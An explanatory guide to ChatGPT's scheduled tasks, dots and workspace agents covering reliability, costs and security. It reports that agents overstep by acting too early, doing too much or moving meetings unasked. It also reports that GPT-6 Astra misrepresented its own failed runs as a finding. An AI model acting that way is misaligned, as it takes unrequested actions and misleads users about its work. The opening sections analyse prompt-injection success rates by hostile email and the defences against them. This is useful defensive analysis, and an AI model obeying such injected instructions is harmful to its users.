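A low rate per attempt can still add up. If each hostile message has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Only hostile messages count toward n. Harmless emails add no injection risk, even if a task handles 300 of them a day. The table gives three cases: 12 hostile emails (one a month for a year), 100 (from someone who keeps trying), and 720 (the daily limit on event-triggered runs).

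| Success rate per hostile message | 12 messages | 100 messages | 720 messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.87% (reported for GPT-6 Sol) | 29% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's test) | 2.5% | 19% | 78% |
| 0.018% (upper estimate from the dots test) | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |

The last rate comes from a rule of thumb for tests without any successes. If none of N independent attempts succeeds, the true rate is probably below 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 16,600 emails, that is 0.018%. But emails in the same simulated inbox aren't really independent, because an agent that has detected one attack may be more likely to detect the next. If each inbox counts as one attempt, the limit is much weaker, and attacks could still succeed in up to 3% of inboxes.

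The table probably overstates the danger from someone who sends the same email 100 times, since a model that resists it once will usually resist it again. It may understate the danger from someone who learns from each failure. Such an attacker can learn from the task's replies, which is another reason to have it write drafts instead of sending replies itself.

These rates also come from skilled attackers, and a successful injection does harm only if the run can do something the attacker wants. For a typical user of a well-filtered task, the yearly risk should be far below the figures in the first column. But attackers can make up for low rates by writing to more people. If someone sent one email to 100,000 people whose tasks would all read it, a 0.21% success rate would mean 210 successful injections.

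### Whether better filtering can solve the problem

OpenAI calls prompt injection "a challenging research problem" and uses several layers of protection to reduce the risk, but it doesn't promise that any setting stops every attack. It considers the remaining risk acceptable for most people and recommends Lockdown Mode to those who handle sensitive data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, said in a post quoted by Willison that the mode was for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they have. He thought the extra security was worth the lost features for these people.

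Willison thinks the only solution is to remove one of the three elements, and that the route for sending data out is usually the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. The restriction also has to be deterministic, meaning that ordinary software applies a fixed rule, because a sufficiently devious attack might also fool a second AI model that checks for suspicious messages or actions. Willison praised Lockdown Mode for its deterministic approach, but added that its existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against determined attackers.

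Willison wrote this in June, and the results for GPT-6 Astra are good evidence that training can do more than it seemed able to then. They don't refute his argument, because an attack success rate of 0.21%, or even zero in a test, doesn't make an action impossible the way a fixed rule can. OpenAI uses such rules in its own products. Enterprise administrators can limit who receives email, and those limits hold even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

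The difference matters more to some users than to others. A parent whose task reads emails from one swimming school and can't send anything is reasonably safe with the default settings. A lawyer or journalist whose task reads email from strangers has more to lose, and someone may be willing to spend weeks attacking that inbox. Lockdown Mode suits that user better, but turning it on probably means losing the trigger. OpenAI lets people turn the mode off for a single chat, which might bring the task back, but would also remove the protection from the chat that reads the strangers' emails.

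## How often unattended runs go wrong

Most runs don't involve a hostile email, but they can still fail. A task may run late or not at all, give a wrong answer, or do something the user didn't ask for. OpenAI has not published how often scheduled tasks fail in these ways. The available evidence is user reports, one outage record and tests of AI models on related work.

### Late and missing runs

OpenAI said in June 2026 that tasks had become faster and more reliable, but it gave no failure rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how much they improved. Its help article also includes no guarantee that any particular share of runs will start on time.

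The most detailed complaints date from before the rebuild. In Tom's Guide's *I let ChatGPT Tasks schedule my day*, the reviewer asked for a reminder to take a coffee break during work and got it at 3 a.m., 12 hours off. ChatGPT had probably saved the wrong time, so checking the next run on the task list would have caught the mistake. Other tasks ran late, and the reviewer advised giving exact times because ChatGPT could misunderstand phrases like "in 5 minutes".

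Users of OpenAI's forum described worse problems. In *GPT-5.1 - Scheduled tasks do not work at all*, a Plus subscriber wrote that tasks created in a project never ran on schedule, even with a simple test prompt. In *Scheduled task paused automaticaly*, a user's daily task kept pausing after several days with the notice "Too many unread executions". The user had opened the notification and read the result in the chat every day, and suspected that results counted as read only when viewed in the separate panel for managing tasks.

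OpenAI may have fixed these faults in June. But it pauses tasks for inactivity, and the old notice suggests that unread results could still count toward that, so occasionally opening results from the Scheduled page is an easy precaution. Forum posts can't show how common a fault is, because people whose tasks run on time have little reason to post.

Outages can also stop runs. Pulsetic's *Increased errors for some ChatGPT users* (2026), a copy of an entry from OpenAI's status history, records 47 minutes of errors on August 10. OpenAI classed the incident as minor, and the entry doesn't mention scheduled tasks. Even if the outage had stopped every run, a daily task set for a random time would have had a 3.3% chance of falling within it.

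An hourly task would have had a 78% chance of losing a run, but its next check would usually have made up for it. A daily task that lost its run would have lost that day's result unless ChatGPT retried it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT does.

Free users will find it harder to notice a late run, because a task due "in the morning" may still be on time if nothing has arrived by 11:00. Paying users with exact times can count late or missing runs, but it takes many runs to learn much. By the rule of thumb used for the injection tests, 30 punctual runs in a row show only that the rate of late or missing runs is probably below 10%.

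### Why small error rates matter

A run that starts on time can still produce a wrong answer. If each run is correct with probability a, and errors are independent, the chance that all n runs are correct is

aⁿ.

At 98% accuracy, 30 daily runs are all correct about 55% of the time, since 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55.

| Accuracy per run | All correct over 7 runs | Over 30 runs | Over 365 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
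| 95% | 70% | 21% | Almost 0% |
| 98% | 87% | 55% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 93% | 74% | 2.6% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 69% |

To have a 90% chance of a month without errors, a daily task needs to be right 99.65% of the time, or wrong about once in 285 runs. That is hard to achieve when a task has several parts. If each briefing has five items and one item in 250 is wrong, only 98% of briefings are entirely correct.

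At 98% accuracy, the user gets an average of 0.6 faulty briefings a month. Most people would tolerate that in a news summary but would be less tolerant of errors in a list of bills due.

The assumption that runs are independent is also doubtful, because a scheduled task uses the same prompt every time. If ChatGPT takes "energy prices" to mean crude oil on Monday, it may well do so again on Tuesday. If every task were either always right or always wrong, 98% of tasks would produce 30 correct briefings a month and 2% would produce 30 wrong ones. The average number of errors would be the same as with independent runs.

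### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Real models seem to fall between these extremes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 models could answer questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each group contains an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layouts.

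The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variations in a group. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. All five could solve every group at least some of the time.

The scores suggest that errors cluster. Passing a group probably required 16 correct answers, four for each of four prompts. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of groups. The actual average was far higher, which makes sense if the models failed repeatedly on a few prompts and almost never on the others. If errors in scheduled tasks cluster the same way, more people would get through the month without an error than the table suggests, but a task that went wrong once would be more likely to go wrong again.

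Asking slightly different versions of one question is fairly similar to running a daily task, where the prompt stays the same and the material changes. Some groups of questions also test whether a model follows strict formatting rules or instructions to leave something out, which are common in saved prompts. But the exam doesn't involve web searches, connected apps or long jobs. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong during development, so the error rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

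Reliability depends heavily on the kind of material. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. A summary of written news should therefore be more dependable than a task that reads prices from a photographed menu. Reliability depends even more on the model. Of twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that Kelly and colleagues highlighted, the weakest passed only 18.6% of the groups. Free accounts use one of OpenAI's smaller models, so they are unlikely to match the top scores.

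Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, is more optimistic. After trying Anthropic's newest model, he wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that AI's remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" (invented claims). That is a reasonable impression from using a top model in person. At 98% accuracy, someone would see one error in 50 answers on average and could correct it immediately. A user with five daily scheduled tasks would get about one error every ten days at that rate, and might not read the answer that contains it.

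### Longer jobs with email, Slack and other files

Models do much worse when a job requires judgment. The research group Epoch AI tested whether they could take over its work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The October test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised every result.

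In one of the mistakes, GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment with so little room for the tested models' output that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This kind of mistake would be especially awkward in an unattended run. For example, a daily task's Gmail search could fail, and ChatGPT could report that no clients had written.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

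Epoch's tasks were much larger than a morning briefing, and the models did better when the work was clearly defined. The best comparison with a scheduled task is making a basic chart, a job that Epoch removed from the test. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate is good enough when someone checks each chart, but not when charts go straight to a client every morning.

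Two other tests use material closer to what a connected app supplies. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, in which models work on long projects using thousands of Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and other files. The top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the 91 tasks. Anthropic has since released better models, and few people would schedule a project that size. But the result is a reason to be careful with requests like "summarize where the project stands", which require ChatGPT to combine information from many messages.

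AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software connects apps so that an event in one can start an action in another, so it is probably the most relevant of these tests to event-triggered tasks. In September, Wade Foster of Zapier announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 41.4% at its highest effort setting, according to eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 28.8%. Benchmark designers tend to choose jobs that are hard for models, so Astra's score doesn't mean that 59% of ordinary automations fail.

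### When something changes during a run

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, messages and a calendar. The phone's clock keeps running while the model thinks, whereas in most tests nothing happens until the model acts. In one scenario, the agent has to add a property viewing with a friend to the calendar, then change the entry if the friend suggests another time. In another, it asks colleagues who will order a cab and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

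Froger and colleagues designed the timed scenarios with scheduled-task products in mind. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting was the best model they tested overall, but it failed on the time-sensitive scenarios. It was still first on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* in June 2026, with 42.1% overall, 79.6% for searching and 69.2% for carrying out a series of actions. If the total is a simple average of the seven categories, GPT-5 averaged about 29% in the other five, which include ambiguous requests, changing circumstances and tools that fail at random.

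GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and newer models would very likely score higher. Part of GPT-5's weakness also matters less for ChatGPT. The conference slides for *GAIA2* report that models that reason at length do well when there is no deadline, and ordinary software handles the waiting in a scheduled task.

The scenarios with changing circumstances are more relevant, since a client can send another Slack message while ChatGPT is still working on the first. The *GAIA2* slides also note that weaker models tended to give up after a few failed attempts to use an app, while strong ones read much more before changing anything. Nobody is there to tell ChatGPT to try again during an unattended run, so it helps to include instructions in the prompt for when an app doesn't respond, even if only "Tell me if you can't open Gmail."

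### Doing more than the user asked

A run can also complete the job and then do something the user didn't ask for. For example, a task that lists overlapping meetings might also move one of them. In a conversation, the user would probably notice at once and move it back. A weekly task could move meetings several times before anyone realized it was the reason colleagues kept getting new invitations.

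Gaia2 counts such runs as failures. It lets the agent read without limit, but compares every change the agent makes with a list of the changes the job requires. Checking only the final state would miss an agent that deleted and then restored something, which could matter a good deal if the deleted item was an invitation to 20 people.

In the HALO test of simulated apps, models acted too early or went too far in about 27% of all responses. The rate for a plain daily summary should be much lower because the model has less to decide.

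OpenAI's own figure is better, with 3.0% of GPT-6 Astra's runs in simulated workplaces having an unintended outcome under the confirmation policy. At that rate, a task would have a 60% chance of at least one unintended outcome in 30 independent runs, though a clear prompt and few permissions should reduce the risk considerably.

OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that Astra had become notably better at understanding what users intend and at restraining itself. But *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*, a newsletter review from the model's launch, found that Astra tended to add text and interface elements that the job didn't need. This is harmless in a draft, but it could cause trouble in a task that edits a shared document every night.

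Counts of serious incidents are less useful for estimating the risk. A headline in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* (Linford, 2026) refers to California's lawsuit against OpenAI over 80 "loss-of-control incidents". These are allegations, and even if all 80 are accurate, we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing the total number of runs.

Read-only access to the calendar would rule out the moved meeting, just as it limits what a hijacked run can do.

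### Checking a task before and after scheduling it

OpenAI hasn't published evidence that a trial run in a regular chat reduces errors, but there is good reason to expect it to when the errors repeat. For example, if ChatGPT misunderstands one daily task in 100 and gets it wrong every time, and 1% of the runs of all other tasks fail at random, the average task produces about 0.6 wrong results in 30 runs. If users catch every misunderstood task in the trial, the average falls to about 0.3, because the trial doesn't prevent the random errors.

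One trial may also be too easy. If the task prepares meeting briefs and the calendar is empty that day, the user learns very little, which is why OpenAI's walkthrough recommends choosing a date with meetings. An empty day is also worth trying, to see whether ChatGPT says there is nothing to report. Neither trial tests the schedule, so the user should check the time of the next run afterward.

Source links make individual results easier to check. OpenAI's example prompt includes instructions to link to the original emails and calendar events and to flag missing details. If one item in a five-item daily briefing is wrong, a user who opens one link at random has a 20% chance of finding it. If one item is wrong every day, opening one random link a day gives the user an 89% chance of finding an error within ten days. Links don't show what ChatGPT left out, so for important work the user occasionally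 has to look through the inbox too.

The best place to look for missing runs is the run history on the Scheduled page, where gaps in the dates are easier to see than in a list of notifications. Starting each result with the period it covers and the date of its newest source also helps, because even someone skimming can then see when Wednesday's briefing repeats Monday's news.

Asking ChatGPT to grade its own past results is a weaker check. In Epoch's November study, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

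None of these checks helps much if a single missed run would do serious harm. An ordinary phone alarm is safer for a reminder to take medicine or leave for the airport, because it doesn't need OpenAI's servers or a language model. The scheduled task can handle extras such as the traffic report.

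## What each plan gets, what it costs and what rivals offer

A free ChatGPT account allows at most three timed runs a day, and a Pro account allows at most 360. The table shows the limits as of late November 2026. The daily maximum is the number of active tasks allowed multiplied by the number of times each can run in a day.

| Plan | Active tasks | Shortest interval | Most timed runs a day | Event-triggered tasks |
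| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 3 | One day | 3 | No |
| Go | 3 | Probably one hour | Probably 72 | No |
| Plus | 5 | One hour | 120 | Yes |
| Business | 10 | One hour | 240 | Yes |
| Edu | 10 | One hour | 240 | If an administrator allows them |
| Pro | 15 | One hour | 360 | Yes |
| Enterprise | 15 | One hour | 360 | If an administrator allows them |

The active-task limits for paying users are the same ones that Sood reported in June.

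It's unclear whether Go includes hourly schedules and exact times. OpenAI says these require "an eligible paid plan" but doesn't list the eligible plans. Go is a paid plan, and OpenAI applies the once-a-day rule only to free users, so Go subscribers can probably schedule hourly tasks. Anyone who pays for Go mainly to get hourly tasks can check by scheduling one right away.

A free user can cover more than three subjects with three tasks, because one task can handle several. For example, a single morning task can report the news, the weather and the day's appointments. Users need separate tasks only for jobs that run at different times or send alerts under different conditions.

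A free user can also set all three tasks to check the same thing, such as an inbox. A single daily check finds a new email after 12 hours on average. With one task each in the morning, afternoon and night windows, the checks might come 6, 6 and 12 hours apart. An email is then equally likely to arrive in one of the shorter gaps, where the average wait is 3 hours, or in the long one, where it is 6, so the overall average is 4.5 hours.

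A Plus subscriber could similarly start five hourly tasks 12 minutes apart and learn of a change to a web page after six minutes on average. But the five tasks may each send an alert about the same change.

Event triggers raise the maximum number of daily runs. If an event-triggered task takes up one of the five places on Plus, it can run up to 720 times a day and the other four tasks can make 96 timed runs between them, for a total of 816. Hardly anyone will get near that, partly because the plan's usage allowance would probably run out first.

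### The price of an extra task

Plus costs $20 a month and allows five active tasks, or $4 per task. Pro comes in three versions at $100, $200 and $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and all three have a limit of 15 tasks. Moving from Plus to the cheapest Pro plan costs $80 more a month and adds ten tasks at $8 each, which is poor value for someone who only wants more tasks.

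Business is much cheaper per task than Plus if each member gets ten tasks, as seems likely. OpenAI charges $20 per user per month for a standard Business seat with annual billing, and requires at least two seats. Two people would therefore pay $40 a month for 20 tasks, while two Plus subscriptions cost the same and include ten in total. But a Business workspace has its own rules. For example, members can't schedule tasks that someone shared from a personal account.

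Pro's main advantage is its larger usage allowance. On October 29, OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on the $100 and $500 plans and dropped a planned cut for the $200 plan. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) attributes the reversal to complaints from subscribers. Business Premium, which costs $100 to $125 per user, also got the increase, but Plus did not.

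### What a silent run uses

A monitoring task runs the model even when there is nothing to report. Each run processes the saved prompt, searches the inbox or web page, and checks the results for anything worth an alert. If a package takes five days to arrive, an hourly check runs about 120 times and sends one useful message.

These silent runs can use part of a plan's allowance or an organization's credits, so OpenAI recommends pausing unneeded tasks or running tasks less often. Checking on a package every three hours instead of every hour, for example, cuts the runs by two thirds and raises the average delay from 30 to 90 minutes, which is usually a worthwhile tradeoff.

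OpenAI is changing how it measures this usage. Until now, ordinary chats have had their own limits, while Work and the coding agent Codex have shared an allowance. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to merge these limits for Plus, Pro and Business users in December and to count tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, instead of messages. OpenAI expects most people to reach their limits less often, but it hadn't published the size of the new allowance when it announced the change.

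Once usage is counted in tokens, a daily task can use more than an hourly one. Suppose an hourly check reads 2,000 tokens each time, and a daily task summarizes 30 newsletters of 2,000 tokens each. The check uses 48,000 tokens a day and the summary uses 60,000. Limiting what a task reads, for example to certain senders or the newest emails, may therefore save more usage than running it less often.

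Conversations with the quick Instant models won't count toward the shared allowance. If the exemption also covers scheduled tasks, simple reminders and short news summaries run on these models won't use any of it either. Tasks that use a slower reasoning model will draw on the same allowance as Codex, so a day of heavy coding could leave too little for the next morning's briefing.

#### When the allowance runs out before the task limit

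Event-triggered tasks run in Work, where a Plus subscriber also has a limit for each five-hour period. OpenAI has published estimates of how many messages this limit allows with different models. The last column of the table divides these estimates by five to give the number of triggered runs a subscriber could sustain per hour if each run used as much of the limit as one message.

| Model | Estimated messages in five hours on Plus | Sustainable runs an hour |
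| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5–45 | 1–9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15–160 | 3–32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15–150 | 3–30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 350–3,000 | 70–600 |

OpenAI separately limits triggers to 30 runs an hour. At that rate, a subscriber using Astra would use up the allowance well before five hours had passed. With either version of Sol, the allowance would last that long only if the runs were very light, and only Luna would leave plenty of the allowance unused.

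These figures are optimistic for unattended work because they apply to jobs on the user's own computer. Jobs in the cloud can use more, and a weekly limit may also apply. The figures also predate the combined allowance, but they show that choosing a smaller model for a busy Slack channel can matter more than the number of tasks the plan allows.

OpenAI temporarily lifted the five-hour limit in the summer and restored it for Plus subscribers in August, around the time of the scheduled-task release. The Apple news site 9to5Mac quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the limit spreads the load on the company's computers and lets OpenAI keep the weekly allowance generous.

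Some subscribers buy credits to use when their allowance runs out. OpenAI deducts usage from the plan's allowance first, then from the credit balance, and Work is among the features that can use credits. Someone who bought credits to finish a presentation could lose some of them overnight to a task that summarizes every message in a busy channel. Pausing such tasks before buying credits avoids this. Subscribers can see what remains under Settings > Usage.

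### Why free users got a small version

When OpenAI announced in August that it was opening scheduled tasks to free accounts, it gave no reason. The explanations people have offered are inferences, some better supported than others.

The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *9亿人免费用，GPT私人秘书来了* (2026), called the free version a trial sample. It said ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, of whom fewer than 50 million (5% to 6%) pay. It argued that three tasks are just enough for a morning briefing, a price alert and a bedtime reminder, and that people who come to like them will pay for exact times and event triggers.

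This theory is plausible because a free user who relies on a morning briefing will eventually want it at a particular time, which a subscription provides. Go also fits the theory, since its subscribers get no triggers and no more tasks than free users, which gives them a reason to upgrade to Plus.

Cost is probably the main reason the free version is so limited. If 1% of the 850 million people who don't pay used all three tasks every day, OpenAI would have to process 25.5 million runs a day. Under Plus limits, the same people could schedule more than a billion runs a day.

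OpenAI has not published what a run costs. If it cost a tenth of a cent, an invented figure, a free user who ran three tasks a day would cost OpenAI 9 cents a month. One new Plus subscription would cover about 220 such users, before the cost of serving the new subscriber. SentinelBench reports a median cost of 23 cents for a ten-minute watch with the waiting tool. At that price per run, the same free user would cost $20.70 a month, more than a Plus subscription brings in. A daily briefing should be much cheaper than ten minutes of monitoring, but the comparison shows why OpenAI would want a low limit and a small model for free accounts.

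OpenAI has been more open about how much computing power dots, its always-on agents, require. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked chief executive Sam Altman why only Pro users had them at first. He said they need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI said more efficient models allowed it to extend access to Plus users later.

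The company also has reason to watch its spending. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors.

Advertising could be another motive. OpenAI sells advertising campaigns in ChatGPT, and a daily briefing gives people a reason to open the app every day. If they see ads there, they could bring in some money even if they never subscribe. OpenAI hasn't linked scheduled tasks to advertising, and in its description of the Go plan it says only that it may test ads in that plan in the future.

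OpenAI probably offered free tasks to attract subscribers, and perhaps to earn advertising revenue, but kept the limits low because of the cost of running them. If cost is the main constraint, free limits could rise as models become cheaper, just as access to dots did.

### Dots

A scheduled task does one job that the user has described, while a dot can take on a continuing responsibility and decide what needs doing. The dot has its own computer in the cloud and works through the user's connected apps.

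OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. A scheduled task could also track the price, but only if the user asked it to.

Dots are closer to Pulse, the daily briefing that OpenAI closed in July, than to scheduled tasks, because they choose their own subjects. Unlike Pulse, they can also act on what they find. When OpenAI announced Pulse's closure, it said such features are most useful when they are personal, can lead to action and stay under the user's control.

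#### Who can have one

OpenAI launched dots on September 29 for Pro and Business Premium users aged 18 or over. On December 2 it extended them to Plus and standard Business seats, and to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The rollout to Plus is gradual, and subscribers pay no extra fee. Free and Go users don't get a dot, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026).

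OpenAI's announcement says dots are already on by default for Enterprise, but Ortiz reports that organizations can try them at no extra cost through January 13 and that they will be on by default after that. An administrator who doesn't want employees to use them may want to check the setting now.

OpenAI has been less clear about how much work a dot can do. During the first month, dots didn't count toward a plan's allowance, and OpenAI promised to publish terms for each plan afterward. McNeal reported that at the end of October OpenAI continued the extended limits instead. Dots come at "no extra cost" on Plus, but that doesn't mean unlimited use, so relying on one to work all day is risky.

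#### What they can do, and on which model

Since late October, Pro users in the United States have been able to exchange text messages with their dots in beta. In November, OpenAI added ChatGPT Wallet, described in *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes. The user saves a payment card once, then reviews the seller, items and total before each purchase and approves the payment with a fingerprint or face scan. Wallet pays with a substitute card number, so neither the dot nor the seller sees the real one.

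Wallet started with Pro users in the United States and is now coming to Plus users there. Its approval screen is better than a general request to "complete the order" because it shows exactly what the user will pay and to whom. The user still has to check whether the dot chose a sensible product.

Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager. OpenAI plans to let dots take notes in meetings and to give each one an email address, so that a user can forward a message that needs attention. The address would also give strangers another way to send hostile instructions unless OpenAI restricts who can write to it.

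At launch, dots ran on GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI began sending some of their work to cheaper models. According to Forlini, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder tasks in LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of everyday jobs such as booking classes and ordering groceries. Plus costs one fifth as much as the cheapest Pro plan, so a saving of that size could let OpenAI afford to offer dots on Plus.

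In OpenAI's earlier security test, the dots that resisted every hostile email ran on Astra. OpenAI may have improved the newer models, but a dot that runs on one of them won't necessarily do as well.

#### Choosing between a task and a dot

A scheduled task is still the better choice for the morning briefing, because the user knows what it will do, when it will run and which prompt to correct if it goes wrong. A dot is better for an apartment search, because the work changes along the way. The dot may need to compare listings on several sites, ask about a viewing and rearrange a calendar.

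Ortiz, who had been skeptical of agents, set one up out of curiosity and was amazed by what it found without further instructions. That is encouraging, but it is one person's experience, and in the studies of unrequested help, models often acted too early or did too much. A Plus subscriber who wants to try a dot could start with read-only access to one or two apps and see how many of its suggestions are useful. Users can pause a dot at any time.

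### Workspace agents for organizations

A scheduled task belongs to one person, except for the team tasks that Enterprise workspaces received in September. Workspace agents are for work that a whole department repeats. To set one up, a member describes the job, reviews a draft plan, adds apps and files, tests the agent, and shares it with colleagues or lists it in the organization's directory.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT workspace agents as a preview for Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans. They cost nothing extra until May 6, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT workspace agents in preview, free until May 6*. OpenAI then expected to start charging credits for them on July 6. An organization that uses them therefore has to budget for each agent's activity as well as its seats.

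As of June, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* described three ways to start an agent automatically: on a schedule, by a message in a Slack channel, or by a request from another program through OpenAI's API. In Slack, the agent can answer every message or only those that mention it by name.

The API trigger is the main advantage over event-triggered tasks, because it lets a company connect almost any system its programmers control. For example, purchasing software could start an agent whenever an employee requests a new supplier, and the agent could check the request and pass it to the right manager.

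In June, a program such as the purchasing software could start the agent through the API but couldn't use the API to learn whether the agent had finished or to retrieve its answer. OpenAI's servers confirmed that they had accepted the request but returned no identifier for the run. A cautious company would have the agent record its result somewhere the software could read, such as a shared spreadsheet.

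#### Whose account the agent uses

The person who builds an agent decides whether each user signs in with their own account or everyone uses a shared connection. Agents in Slack must use shared connections. If a manager connects a personal Gmail account, anyone who can use the agent may be able to use it to access the manager's email. OpenAI recommends a separate service account with access only to what the agent needs.

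By default, workspace agents ask for approval before every change they make in an app. The agent's builder can turn these approvals off or set different rules for particular actions. The usual default for personal accounts is less strict and lets ChatGPT make low-risk changes without asking.

The builder can also restrict the details of an action, for instance by allowing email only to company addresses. OpenAI's software generates the rule from a plain-language description, and the builder reviews it before it takes effect. The rules apply to what the agent requests from an app, not to what the app returns. If a rule forbids searching for the word "confidential", a search for "budget" can still bring up a confidential email. To keep the agent from seeing such emails, the organization has to limit what the connected account can access.

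If two colleagues want the same morning summary, sharing a link to a scheduled task is better than building a workspace agent. It takes less setup, and each colleague keeps their own app connections. An agent makes more sense when many people depend on the result and someone has time to maintain it. OpenAI keeps earlier versions of each agent, so the builder can restore one if a change causes problems.

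### Codex automations

Programmers can also schedule work in Codex through a separate feature called automations. Scheduled tasks handle reminders, updates and monitoring in ChatGPT, while a programmer who wants an agent to examine a project's code every night would use an automation.

Codex can run on the programmer's computer or in the cloud. Since September 29, the cloud version has kept working while that computer sleeps, in a workspace that already contains the project's code and tools. A related product, Codex Security Cloud, can scan GitHub repositories on a schedule, check new changes and prepare fixes for a person to review. The product requires separate permissions and billing setup.

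Automations can use a lot of a plan's allowance without anyone noticing. A post in the *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* on OpenAI's forum lists them among the features that keep working in the background. According to the post, usage depends on the model, the size of the job and the amount of code and text, not on the number of prompts. One nightly review of a large project could therefore use more than a week of short news briefings. A subscriber whose allowance runs out unexpectedly can check the automations in Codex as well as the Scheduled page in ChatGPT.

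### Always-on assistants from other companies

OpenAI's competitors are also selling assistants that work while the user is away. Meta launched Muse on September 8, two weeks after ChatGPT's free accounts got scheduled tasks. Anthropic followed with Claude Duet, a research preview, on October 21. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) notes that neither was available to consumers in Europe when dots arrived there in December. Forlini also names the startup Instinct as a rival.

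These products compete more directly with dots than with a free user's three scheduled tasks. In early December, dots were the only always-on assistants that any of the three large companies offered in Europe. That lead may not last, since OpenAI's European release came about two months after the American one, a delay Ortiz attributes to regulatory approval.

Rivals also have to pay for computing power. According to a November Fortune report that Forlini cites, Elon Musk described the costs of Grok's bots as unsustainably high. A company can reduce these costs with cheaper models or pass them on through subscriptions, credits and usage limits. It therefore makes sense to compare how much background work each assistant's price includes, since a low monthly fee is of little use if the allowance runs out after a few days.
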